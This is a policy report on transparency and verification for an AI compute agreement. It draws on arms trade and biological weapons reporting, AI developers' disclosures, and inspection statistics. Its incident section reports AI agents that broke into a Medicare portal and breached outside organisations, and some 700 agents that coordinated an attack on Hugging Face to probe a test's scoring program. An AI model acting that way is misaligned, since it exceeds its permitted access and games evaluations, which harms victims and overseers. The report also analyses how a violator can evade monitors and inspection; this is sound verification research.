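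The Register received reports from 68 of the UN's 193 members, or 35%, while the treaty's reporting rate was 64%. Members of the treaty sent 62 of the Register's 68 reports. Only six came from the nearly 80 UN members outside the treaty: Belarus, Israel, Kuwait, Thailand, Türkiye and Ukraine. In 2021 the treaty's members added a box to their reporting form that lets a state share the same report with the UN. By August 2026, according to Nijs, states had used it to share 41 of the 70 treaty reports on 2025.

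Reporting to the register rose sharply between the reports for 2020 and those for 2021, the first that states could pass on by ticking the new box. The UN's disarmament office was also running training workshops and contacting governments in these years, so the box may not explain the whole increase. Still, a drafter could copy it so that a company or state that has already written a report for one body can submit it to another with a single tick.

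States can report even without a legal duty to do so. In the early 2000s, long before the treaty, more than 100 states voluntarily reported to the Register in most years. Participation later fell a long way, and nothing in the Register's rules could stop it.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information every year as a confidence-building measure, and in 1987 they drew up the first forms. The current forms cover high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, vaccine factories, relevant laws and past weapons programmes.

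Members called the measures "politically binding" but have never agreed on what that means. Some governments think they are obliged to send a return each year, while others think they are only encouraged to. Delegates were still restating both positions in August 2025, according to *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025), a daily report from CBW Events on the convention's meetings.

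In 2023, members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) sent 104 returns, the first time the total had passed 100. That was about 56% of the possible number, a share that had never passed half before 2021. The public can read only 31 of the 104. *BWC confidence-building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, reports these figures along with interviews about the system, conducted between May 2023 and January 2024. Of the 53 people interviewed, 38 worked on or with national delegations and 15 were independent experts. Most of the delegations came from countries that send returns regularly, so the sample probably leans towards people who think reporting is worthwhile, which gives their complaints more weight.

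Many interviewees worried about wrong or missing information. Several thought that states share only what they want to, and some doubted that a government would volunteer anything incriminating or anything that others couldn't already find. They suspected certain states of deliberately omitting information, but they also described innocent causes, such as different ideas of what counts as biodefence, bad translations, and officials who don't know which of their country's laboratories are relevant.

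Nobody is responsible for telling these cases apart. The convention's small support unit in Geneva publishes participation statistics but has neither the staff nor the mandate to analyse the returns. There is no formal procedure for checking a return or asking its author about a gap. A few delegations told Shearer and colleagues that they raise questions privately with other governments, which doesn't help others with the same questions.

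States may submit returns in any of six languages. One interviewee recalled an estimate that translating them all would cost about $1 million a year, nearly half of the convention's annual budget. A 2024 website update added automatic translation, but only for public returns, because an outside company owns the software.

Some of the secrecy may not be deliberate. Several interviewees suspected that certain governments did not know their returns were restricted, or had restricted them years ago and never reconsidered. A drafter could prevent this by making publication the default and requiring a party to renew any restriction each year.

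Many delegations said that compiling a return taught them about their own country's laboratories and helped them find gaps in their laws, a benefit the exercise's designers may not have expected. The first return takes by far the most work. Of the 128 states that had sent one by 2020, 88 took part in at least half of the following years, so helping a state with its first return may lead to years of further reporting.

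### What the Soviet returns left out

The Soviet Union helped found the Biological Weapons Convention, then secretly violated it on a huge scale during the 1970s and 1980s. Much of the weapons work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Moscow took part in the convention's information exchange from the first round in 1987. It listed laboratories, including some belonging to the Ministry of Defence, but did not disclose that it was developing weapons.

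The early forms made concealment easy. They covered laboratories, publications, scientific contacts and outbreaks, and members added the question about past weapons programmes only at their next review conference. A government could give a laboratory's true name and location while hiding its real purpose. Parts of the Soviet declaration were correct in that respect, but it was badly incomplete.

Western governments learned about the programme in other ways. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, while American officials suspected a leak from a nearby military laboratory. Ten years later Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the network. American and British experts visited several sites in 1991 and met with evasion. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme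 had existed, and Russia acknowledged it in its return for that year. The United States and Britain thought that account was incomplete as well.

Making the exchange compulsory would probably not have prevented this failure, since a government already violating a binding ban on the weapons would likely have been willing to lie on a compulsory form. Members had no right to follow up on the information in the forms, and the evasions of 1991 suggest that even a visit achieves little unless the host has to answer the visitors' questions. The returns gave the Soviet Union some cover, since it could point to its participation as a sign of openness.

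### The attempt to add verification

Members spent years negotiating a binding protocol to strengthen the convention, but the talks collapsed in 2001. A new working group has been discussing compliance and verification, among other subjects, under a mandate from 2022. On 18 August 2026 the chair announced that delegates had provisionally agreed on 90.6% of the text of the group's draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

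The provisional agreements bind nobody unless the group adopts the whole report. The group works by consensus, and Iran and Russia have raised objections at recent sessions. The United States questioned the term "legally binding" in the passages on verification, and India wanted any arrangement to apply equally to every member. The group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, ahead of a review conference in 2027.

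Delegates have also said that they can't simply convert the existing returns into declarations for a verification system. According to CBW Events, they noted in the 2025 debate that the returns were not designed to assess compliance, and some preferred to work on verification instead of improving the returns. The information exchange, which began in 1987, has therefore produced almost four decades of data in a form that a future verifier may not be able to use. Drafters of an AI agreement who plan to start with voluntary reports could ask from the beginning for the items and units that a later inspector would need.

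### Capacity, concealment and the effect of a duty

Governments can fail to report for reasons other than secrecy. By October 2025, 41 states had not sent the 2024 arms trade report they owed, and 26 of them are least developed countries or small island developing states. The Stimson Center's *Understanding ATT Reporting Challenges* (2025) summarises research that traced many reporting problems to a lack of staff and money. In the debate on biological weapons, Bhutan argued that the main obstacle to sending returns was resources rather than political will. Several people interviewed by Shearer and colleagues said that the same few officials in a small country often have to write reports for several treaties.

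The pattern becomes clearer if one sorts all 113 countries in Stohl and Bramlett's lists by the same UN categories:

| 2024 report, as of October 2025 | Least developed and small island states | All other members |
|---|---|---|
| None sent | 26 | 15 |
| Private | 7 | 15 |
| Public, with a stated omission | 0 | 15 |
| Public, with no stated omission | 8 | 27 |
| Total | 41 | 72 |

Poor and small island states failed to report 63% of the time, against 21% for other states. All 15 states that published a report with a stated omission were in the second group, and 11 of them were European. The missing reports seem largely due to limited capacity, while the stated omissions come from governments that can report but choose to leave something out.

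Lack of capacity doesn't explain every missing report. France, one of the world's largest arms exporters, was among the 41, along with Austria and Hungary. All three had reported in earlier years, and France had also sent its 2023 report late, so poor administration is a more likely explanation than a decision to hide information. But a missing report from France leaves far more trade unreported than a missing report from Tuvalu, and a simple count of reports gives them equal weight. A shortage of staff also doesn't make reporting impossible, since nine of the 50 states that reported on time were least developed or small island states.

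The right to withhold accounts for only some of the missing data. A state that sends no report is breaking the treaty, because the exception in Article 13(3) covers only information left out of a report. The exception explains the 15 stated omissions and perhaps some of the unmarked ones. It may even have increased the total amount of data reported, because a government that could not leave out its shipments to Ukraine might have sent no report or never joined the treaty. No one can observe what those governments would have done under a stricter rule.

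A legal duty to report does not guarantee data either. When the treaty's members first counted their reports for 2023, 57% had arrived. Late filing later raised that figure to 72%. The first count was close to the 56% of members who sent returns that year under the disputed political commitment on biological weapons. The two groups of countries and the two forms differ too much to compare precisely, but a binding duty without help, reminders or consequences seems to have a modest effect on whether a report arrives on time.

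It is harder to judge how much all this damaged verification, because none of the three arrangements has a procedure for verifying compliance. The Arms Trade Treaty also doesn't limit how many weapons a country may sell, so an unreported quantity can't hide a breach of such a limit, though it could under a cap on training runs. The Soviet case is the only one here in which the returns are known to have failed to reveal a large violation. Compulsory systems can also miss violations, as when Iraq hid an enrichment programme from nuclear inspectors.

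The parties to an AI agreement would mostly resemble the 72 countries in the table's right-hand column. They would be few, rich and well staffed, and the companies that run large clusters already keep records of those clusters. Of the 72 countries, 57 (79%) sent a report, but only 27 (38%) published one without a stated omission. Drafters should therefore expect most parties to report something and should worry more about what they leave out. The omissions are unlikely to be random. Governments that published their rifle imports in detail left blanks for the weapons they had sent to a war, and parties to an AI agreement would probably leave out the clusters that their armed forces and intelligence agencies use.

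## How AI developers have used their freedom to withhold

AI developers nearly always publish what their models can do but rarely how much computation they used to train them. Customers choose models by their abilities, so companies benefit from publishing these, while disclosing the amount of computation mostly helps rivals. A verifier checking a limit on training runs would much rather know the amount of computation.

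### What companies publish about their models

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators. Each indicator records whether a company adequately discloses one piece of information, such as the size of its training data. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon ranked in the middle.

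The companies disclosed least about their training data, their training computation, and the use and effects of their finished models. They were more open about evaluations, but often gave too little detail for an outsider to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. This matters to a verifier because a model trained on a test's questions can get a misleading score on it.

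The fall in scores since 2024 is partly due to changes in method. The researchers rewrote the indicators and made several of them harder to meet, according to the index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). They also added four companies, including the two lowest scorers. All 14 companies in the 2024 edition filed their own reports, but only seven of the 13 did in 2025. Companies that file reports score considerably higher.

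Still, some companies became more secretive. In 2024 the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed that training its flagship model had taken 6 × 10²³ FLOP and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. In 2025 it disclosed neither figure, although it still had one of the three highest scores. A verifier could have checked the 2024 figures against each other. They imply 220 to 290 billion operations per joule. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, would perform about 290 billion operations per joule, so the figures were at least plausible.

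Even a perfect score of 100 would not give a verifier enough information. The indicators cover the hardware a company used to build its flagship model, but not how many chips it owns in total or where its clusters are, so a company with a secret data centre could still get full marks.

### Promises to the White House and at Seoul

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on the safety and security of their AI systems. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke these into 30 indicators and looked for evidence that each company had met them. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of the scores, then settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

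The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed about a year after the others. The averages hide large differences between items:

| Item | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reports what its model can do | 16 |
| Belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Reports inappropriate uses of its model | 15 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 |
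| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Tests its model for every type of risk the commitments name | 2 |
| Has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |

All 16 companies got the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium set up under the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. But the researchers found no evidence that companies gave the government non-public information through the consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing such information, because they had agreements that let the institute test their models directly.

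Companies also published little about how they protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average score for this commitment was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, which is too high to fit the company scores it reports.) A company can reasonably keep the details of its security secret, but each item under this commitment had been documented by at least one company.

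The study is better evidence of what outsiders can check than of whether companies kept their commitments, and for about half the items outsiders could check nothing. The 53% figure is not a compliance rate, because only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company could have kept the other seven without disclosing it and scored zero on them, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

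The evidence on the Seoul commitments is thinner. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the 16 original signatories, all of which promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks. By March 2025 at least ten had done so: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. These ten appear in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The list records that a framework exists, which is much easier to establish than whether the company follows it.

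### The G7 reporting framework

The G7, a group of large democracies, has tried to make companies' reports more uniform. In 2023 it launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, has run a reporting framework for the code.

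The first version asked 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects such as how an organisation identifies risks, handles incidents and labels AI-generated content. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviews the 24 reports submitted by late November 2025. (The OECD counts 25 in the first round.) Nine came from Japan and seven from the United States. The organisations that reported included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as a consulting firm with fewer than ten employees and a South Korean preparatory school. None of the 24 reports came from Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer.

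The reports are hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models. The reports had no length limit, and according to the annex by Bogen and colleagues, Anthropic's was 10 pages long and Microsoft's was 60. About a third of the organisations relied heavily on links to other documents. A company can later edit or delete a linked page, so readers may not be able to tell what it originally reported.

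Some of the vagueness came from the questions, many of which asked whether an organisation did something but not how. Companies described their safety tests but rarely gave results, and most didn't separate what they already did from what they planned to do. Bogen and colleagues noticed that some large developers under close public scrutiny gave less detail than they could have and instead pointed to documents they had written for other purposes. Those companies had the staff to say more, so limited capacity, the excuse given in treaty reporting, doesn't apply to them.

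Nobody routinely checks that the answers are accurate. The OECD's staff verify that an organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but they will not assess the substance of the answers, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The OECD may privately ask for supporting information, and it may remove an organisation from its website for inaccurate answers or for conduct that doesn't match them. But its staff don't look for such mismatches, so somebody else would have to find them.

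The OECD launched a second version in May 2026, with separate questions for organisations that build models and those that only use them, which should make the answers easier to compare. The OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organisations, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, had pledged to complete it. The answers will still describe how organisations manage risk, which is of little help to someone trying to count chips or training runs.

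### How long developers took to report incidents

Several incidents in which developers lost control of a model became known in 2026. Most involved AI agents, models that can act on their own by browsing websites or running programs.

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine during an internal test broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Prime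 Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach two weeks later.

The government heard about the breach 83 days after it happened. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, and at least 29 passed afterwards. A reporting deadline could have shortened only the second period. To shorten the first, OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents better or review their records sooner.

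The wait left the portal vulnerable for longer. Its security hole stayed open for at least 34 days after OpenAI knew of it, until Services Australia took the portal offline on 15 September. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company should have given notice sooner, even with partial information.

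The government caused some of the delay before the public heard. Nobody at Services Australia noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office learned of it after nine days. The agency's security chief also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. An agency with an embarrassing flaw in its website may want less disclosure, though drafters tend to assume that whoever receives a report will want more.

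The other large incidents of 2026 followed different courses:

| Incident | Event | Developer aware | Disclosure | Delay since event | Delay since awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | OpenAI told the government on 10 September; the prime minister told the public on 24 September | 83 days to the government, 97 to the public | At least 29 days to the government, 43 to the public |
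| Google's breach during a test | May | Unclear | Google confirmed it in September, after a press report | 3 to 5 months | Unclear |
| Anthropic models in three organisations' systems | From April | Unclear | Anthropic announced it on 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | Unclear |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face announced it on 16 July; OpenAI admitted its part later that month | 3 days for Hugging Face, 7 to 18 for OpenAI | At most 11 days for OpenAI |

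(Dates in the Medicare row are Australian except for the event, and the delays count from 19 June.) Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed the attack on it before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Anthropic's breaches happened during cybersecurity tests that it had set up wrongly, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Without knowing when Anthropic and Google learned of their breaches, nobody can tell whether they were slow to find them or slow to report them. A drafter can avoid this by requiring every incident report to give the date of the incident and the date the developer learned of it.

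Four cases are too few for an average, and the table omits any incident that a company found and kept secret.

OpenAI has since set itself deadlines. On 16 September it published six more incidents and announced a new reporting process (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). An email among the Australian documents cites news reports that the targets are six business days for an incident that is "ready for disclosure" and 12 for one that needs a minor investigation. OpenAI decides when an incident is ready, so it has some control over when the deadline period starts. In October it disclosed four more incidents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). It rated two of them critical, and it discovered and disclosed those two only months after they happened.

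### What voluntary disclosure has produced

At the inquiry, Kwon agreed that Australia might never have learned of the Medicare breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The government's own systems had missed the intrusion. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It found the incidents by searching around 50 petabytes of records, using about 7,000 dedicated processors at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. No outside inspector had the records needed for this search, and few could have afforded it.

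Some of the most detailed evidence came from outsiders to whom OpenAI gave access. On 26 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, published investigations of the Hugging Face attack alongside OpenAI's own. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although the test should have kept them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked, which nobody could have determined from Hugging Face's servers alone.

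OpenAI opened these records after the victim had already made the attack public, so the investigations are weak evidence of how a company behaves when nobody outside suspects anything. The Medicare case is better evidence because Australia suspected nothing and OpenAI still reported the breach, though late and to a public mailbox. OpenAI reported it during a review that Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* traces to the publicity about Hugging Face, so embarrassment over one public incident may have led the company to disclose the others.

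Public rankings can have a similar effect. When companies were first asked to file reports for the transparency index, in 2024, they released new information on 16.6 indicators on average. Some of the gain didn't last, as AI21's missing figures show. Voluntary disclosure seems to work best while someone is paying attention, so it is a poor basis for an agreement that has to last for years.

### What the newer laws make compulsory

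The European Union's AI Act requires the disclosure that companies are least willing to make voluntarily. A developer must notify the European Commission when it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It must also keep technical documentation, including the computation used and the training time, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The public doesn't see these figures. These duties also cover American and Chinese developers that put their models on the EU market, so a European regulator can learn things about both countries' developers that neither government would tell the other. Models that a company keeps for internal use may not be covered.

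The Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. OpenAI signed the code. According to *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026), the deadlines didn't cover an incident on a German wiki that OpenAI confirmed in early September.

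California's SB 53 has a similar gap. Most of the incidents it defines involve actual death or injury, and the rest involve catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach involved neither, so California would probably not have required a report of it. Developers must report the incidents the law does cover within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline instead of 15 days.

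If these deadlines had applied to the Medicare breach and run from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August under California's rule and by 15 August under New York's. Australia would have learned of the breach two to four weeks sooner, but still at least 57 days after it happened. Drafters who want faster reports should therefore require companies to search agents' records at fixed intervals. The deadline should also run from when a company has reasonable grounds to suspect an incident, because if it runs from when the company is certain, the company can investigate for weeks without missing it.

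Compulsory reporting can be slow as well. In March 2025 a contractor for a New South Wales agency uploaded the personal data of up to 3,000 flood victims to ChatGPT. The state already had a mandatory notification scheme for data breaches, but the agency took more than six months to disclose this one. It gave much the same reason as OpenAI, that it wanted to get the facts right first. iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT* calls slow disclosure "the bane" of such schemes.

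### How to tell whether compulsion does better

Nobody yet knows whether AI developers disclose more under compulsory reporting than under voluntary reporting. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that most of the rules were too new to provide evidence either way. Counting reports won't settle the question, because a rise after a law takes effect could mean that companies are reporting a larger share of incidents or that their models are misbehaving more.

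A researcher could compare incidents that a law covers with incidents it leaves out, at the same companies, before and after the law takes effect. If reporting delays shrink only for the covered incidents, the law is probably the cause. The comparison needs a common definition of an incident and reliable dates for when each incident happened, was discovered and was reported. It would also have to allow for changes companies made on their own after the summer of 2026, though those should affect both groups.

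The harder problem is estimating how many incidents go unreported. One method comes from ecology, where researchers use it to count animals they can't all catch. Suppose a company reports 40 incidents in a year. Victims, journalists and auditors independently find 12, and nine of those are on the company's list. The list then seems to capture 9/12, or 75%, of all incidents, which puts the total at about

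40 × 12 / 9 ≈ 53,

so the company has left out about 13. These numbers are invented, and the method assumes that the outsiders' chance of finding an incident doesn't depend on whether the company reported it. In practice, a noisy attack is easier for everyone to notice, and a company has more reason to report what outsiders have already found. Both would make the overlap too large and the estimate of missing incidents too low.

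An auditor could avoid this bias by reading a random sample of agents' records, because incidents that drew little attention would be as likely to be selected as those that drew a lot. The outside auditors promised in the White House accord could do this if the companies gave them the complete records to sample from. An auditor who samples only from records the company has selected will miss whatever the company left out.

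## Calculating how far missing information weakens detection

Suppose two rival states, A and B, agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the cap in the earlier example. Each must declare every covered cluster, meaning any group of at least 1,000 connected AI chips, and every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. But each may withhold the clusters it uses for national security and any runs on them. State A declares 100 clusters but doesn't reveal how many it has withheld, and the agreement gives B no right to ask.

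With the chips assumed earlier, a cluster of 10,000 reaches the cap in about 29 days and a cluster of 1,000 in about 289 days. B wants to know how likely it would be to detect A breaking the cap. That depends on how much information is missing, and even more on whether A chose what to leave out.

### Random gaps and chosen gaps

Suppose A must report the daily electricity use of a declared cluster that draws 10 megawatts (MW) when it trains a model and 6 MW when it doesn't. The cluster trains on 30 of 300 days, so its true average is 6.4 MW. If a faulty meter loses 30 days at random, it will lose about three training days and 27 others, and the average of the remaining 270 stays close to 6.4 MW. But if A withholds the 30 training days, the remaining 270 average exactly 6 MW, which is what B would see from a cluster that never trained.

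The faulty meter loses days at random, so the missing days resemble the ones B has. B can therefore estimate the overall average from the days it has, and its error shrinks as it collects more. When A withholds days because of what they would show, the missing days differ from the rest, and collecting more days doesn't reduce the error. If A kept withholding days in the same way, B would still get an average of 6 MW from ten times as many days.

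Gaps can also depend on something the verifier can see. For example, poor and small island states failed to send their arms trade reports three times as often as other states. An analyst can correct for that by averaging within each group, as long as the states in a group that did not report resemble the ones that did.

The national security exception in the example rules this out, because it exempts clusters based on their use. Even if A is honest, its 100 declared clusters are mostly commercial, so B can learn little from them about the clusters A's armed forces use.

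### Worst-case bounds

When B can't justify any assumption about the missing data, it can still calculate the best and worst cases. For example, 72 of 113 states sent their arms trade reports for 2024. If those reports had tested compliance and had all been clean, the compliance rate would have been between 64% (72/113), if none of the other 41 states complied, and 100%, if all of them did. Checking the 72 reports more carefully wouldn't narrow this range, because its width is the share of reports that are missing.

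An assumption about the silent states can narrow the range. For instance, if at least 80% of them complied, overall compliance was at least 93%. Starting from the bounds shows anyone who doubts the 93% that the 80% is the number to dispute.

In an agreement between two states, B needs a bound on computation instead of a percentage of parties. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes compute accounting, a way to get this bound. A data centre's operator keeps a register of what its chips did, a verifier checks the register, and the operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

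If A withholds 20 days of records from a cluster of 10,000 chips, it could have performed at most 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming the chips ran at 40% of their maximum speed. This is below the cap, so B loses nothing by letting A keep those records secret, provided B has verified the rest. At 60% of maximum speed, however, the chips would reach the cap in 19 days, so B should use the highest efficiency it thinks possible.

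The other number is the size of the allowance for unexplained time. An operator can pause a training run, save it and resume it elsewhere, and Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could carry out one large run together. The allowance therefore has to cover all of A's clusters combined. If each of the 100 declared clusters had 10,000 chips, A could leave only about seven hours unexplained at each one before the total was enough for a forbidden run.

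B can't do this sum for the withheld clusters, because it doesn't know how many chips they contain. The total supply of chips bounds that number only very loosely. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace all but around a million.

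The AI Futures Project, whose Plan A scenario has the United States and China pausing AI development together, is more optimistic. It estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The remaining 1.5% of 20.2 million chips is about 300,000. If one owner had them all and they were as fast as the chips in the example, they would reach the cap in 23 hours.

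### What random inspection can find

Now suppose that A breaks the agreement at five of its 100 declared clusters, and B inspects ten that it picks at random. The first cluster B visits is innocent with probability 95/100. If it is, 94 of the remaining 99 are innocent, and so on. The chance that all ten are innocent is

95/100 × 94/99 × 93/98 × … × 86/91 ≈ 0.58,

so B has a 42% chance of finding at least one violation. With 30 inspections the chance rises to 84%, and B would need 45 to reach 95%. In general, with N declared clusters, D of them in violation and n inspected, the detection probability is

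1 − [(N − D)(N − D − 1) … (N − D − n + 1)] / [N(N − 1) … (N − n + 1)].

Nuclear inspectors do the same calculation when they decide how many containers of material to open. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses an approximate formula. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that the formula's sample sizes are within three items of the exact ones in every case that matters for the agency's inspections.

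The formula assumes that an inspector who visits a violating cluster always recognises the violation. If inspectors recognise it 80% of the time, ten inspections have about a 35% chance of detecting A, instead of 42%.

The calculation also assumes a fixed number of violations, but A chooses that number. A can break the cap in a month with a single cluster of 10,000 chips. If A uses only one, B has a 10% chance of finding it with ten inspections and would have to inspect 95 clusters for a 95% chance. By the same arithmetic, the nuclear agency has a better chance of detecting a diversion when the diverter has to take a little material from many containers to collect enough for a bomb.

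### The weakest route

All of this assumes that A cheats where B can inspect. If A instead moves the forbidden work to clusters it has not declared, B can rely only on satellites, spies and other outside monitoring. If that monitoring has a 10% chance of finding the violation, B's chance of detecting it stays at 10% however many declared clusters B visits.

| Declared clusters inspected | Five declared clusters in violation | One declared cluster in violation | Work moved to withheld clusters | Lowest rate A can choose |
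|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| 10 | 42% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 30 | 84% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 10% | 10% |

Inspections after the tenth gain B nothing against a violator that knows these numbers. B would do better to spend the money on outside monitoring, where each extra percentage point of detection helps until both routes carry the same chance of being detected.

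In general, when a party knows the odds and can choose where to cheat, the detection rate of the whole agreement is the rate on its weakest route. With 30 inspections, averaging the routes' rates of 84% and 10% gives 47%, which overstates B's real chance almost fivefold. Analysts of nuclear inspections have long used the lowest rate. *Statistical Analysis Of Convergence And Error Propagation In Stochastic Model* explains that their models have to consider the many ways a state could divert material within a facility and take the lowest detection probability among them.

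The 10% is invented, and the true figure would depend heavily on the size of the withheld clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that outsiders can find most data centres with at least 10,000 H100-class chips, which draw about 10 MW, if nobody is trying to hide them. Smaller ones are much harder to detect. If a state tries to hide a data centre, they think nobody could rule out even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They conclude that as the computation needed for a violation falls, finding hidden capacity is the first part of verification to fail, and that without the ability to find it "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show".

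The level of the cap matters for the same reason. Strict caps in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP within a year takes about 800 of the chips in the example, while reaching 10²⁷ takes about 79,000, and a site that large is difficult to hide.

A right to withhold also makes outside monitoring harder. A satellite picture of an undeclared cluster is no longer evidence of a breach, so B must also find out what the cluster is computing. If B locates half of A's withheld clusters and can recognise a forbidden run at one in five of those, its detection rate is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%.

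Using several methods on the same cluster does raise the chance of detection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent methods. Three rely on equipment in or attached to the chips, and the others on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. If each independently caught a violation 30% of the time, the probability that at least one of the six would catch it is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%. B can't install the equipment at a withheld cluster, so only three methods remain and the probability falls to 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. Even that is generous, because a government can weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews by frightening its engineers.

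### Cross-checking two incomplete records

Comparing a seller's record with a buyer's can reveal omissions only if both records exist. If each side independently reports with probability p, both records exist with probability p².

Only 44% of the 113 states that owed an arms trade report published one, so an outside analyst could expect to find both reports for 0.44², or 19%, of the trades between these states. The analyst would see at least one report for 69% of trades, which may create an impression of openness, but a single report can't be checked against anything. If both sides count actual deliveries in only about 30% of exporter-importer pairs, as estimated earlier, the analyst could compare only roughly 6% of trades on equal terms. Member governments can also read the private reports, which raises the share of states whose reports they can see to 64%, so they would find both reports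 for 0.64², or 41%, of trades.

Buyers and sellers may not report independently, so the true share of matched trades could be higher or lower than 19%. With 44% of states on each side reporting, it could be anything from zero to 44%. Wealthy European states tend to publish and also trade a lot with one another, which raises the share. But a buyer and seller who both want to hide a particular transfer can both leave it out. Poland and Ukraine, for example, would have had the same reason to keep quiet about Polish weapons. If buyers and sellers do this for one trade in ten, an analyst might match a third of all trades without matching any of the important ones.

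For chips, a drafter can easily improve these odds by requiring one side to report. If every seller reports and 44% of buyers do, the share of matched sales rises from 19% to 44%. Sellers are the obvious choice because few companies make advanced AI chips.

### Uncertainty, moving costs and repeated checks

The weakest-route result assumes that the violator is well informed, can move its work without extra effort or expense, and cheats once. Relaxing any of these assumptions can change the result.

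**The violator may not know how likely it is to be caught.** Suppose the forbidden work needs five clusters, B inspects ten declared ones, and outside monitoring finds only 10% of violations at withheld sites. A doesn't know that rate. It thinks B may have a spy in A's defence ministry and considers 10% and 90% equally likely, so it expects a rate of 50%. Using the declared clusters looks safer to A, because the chance of detection there is 42%. If A uses them, B's chance of detecting the violation is 42% instead of 10%.

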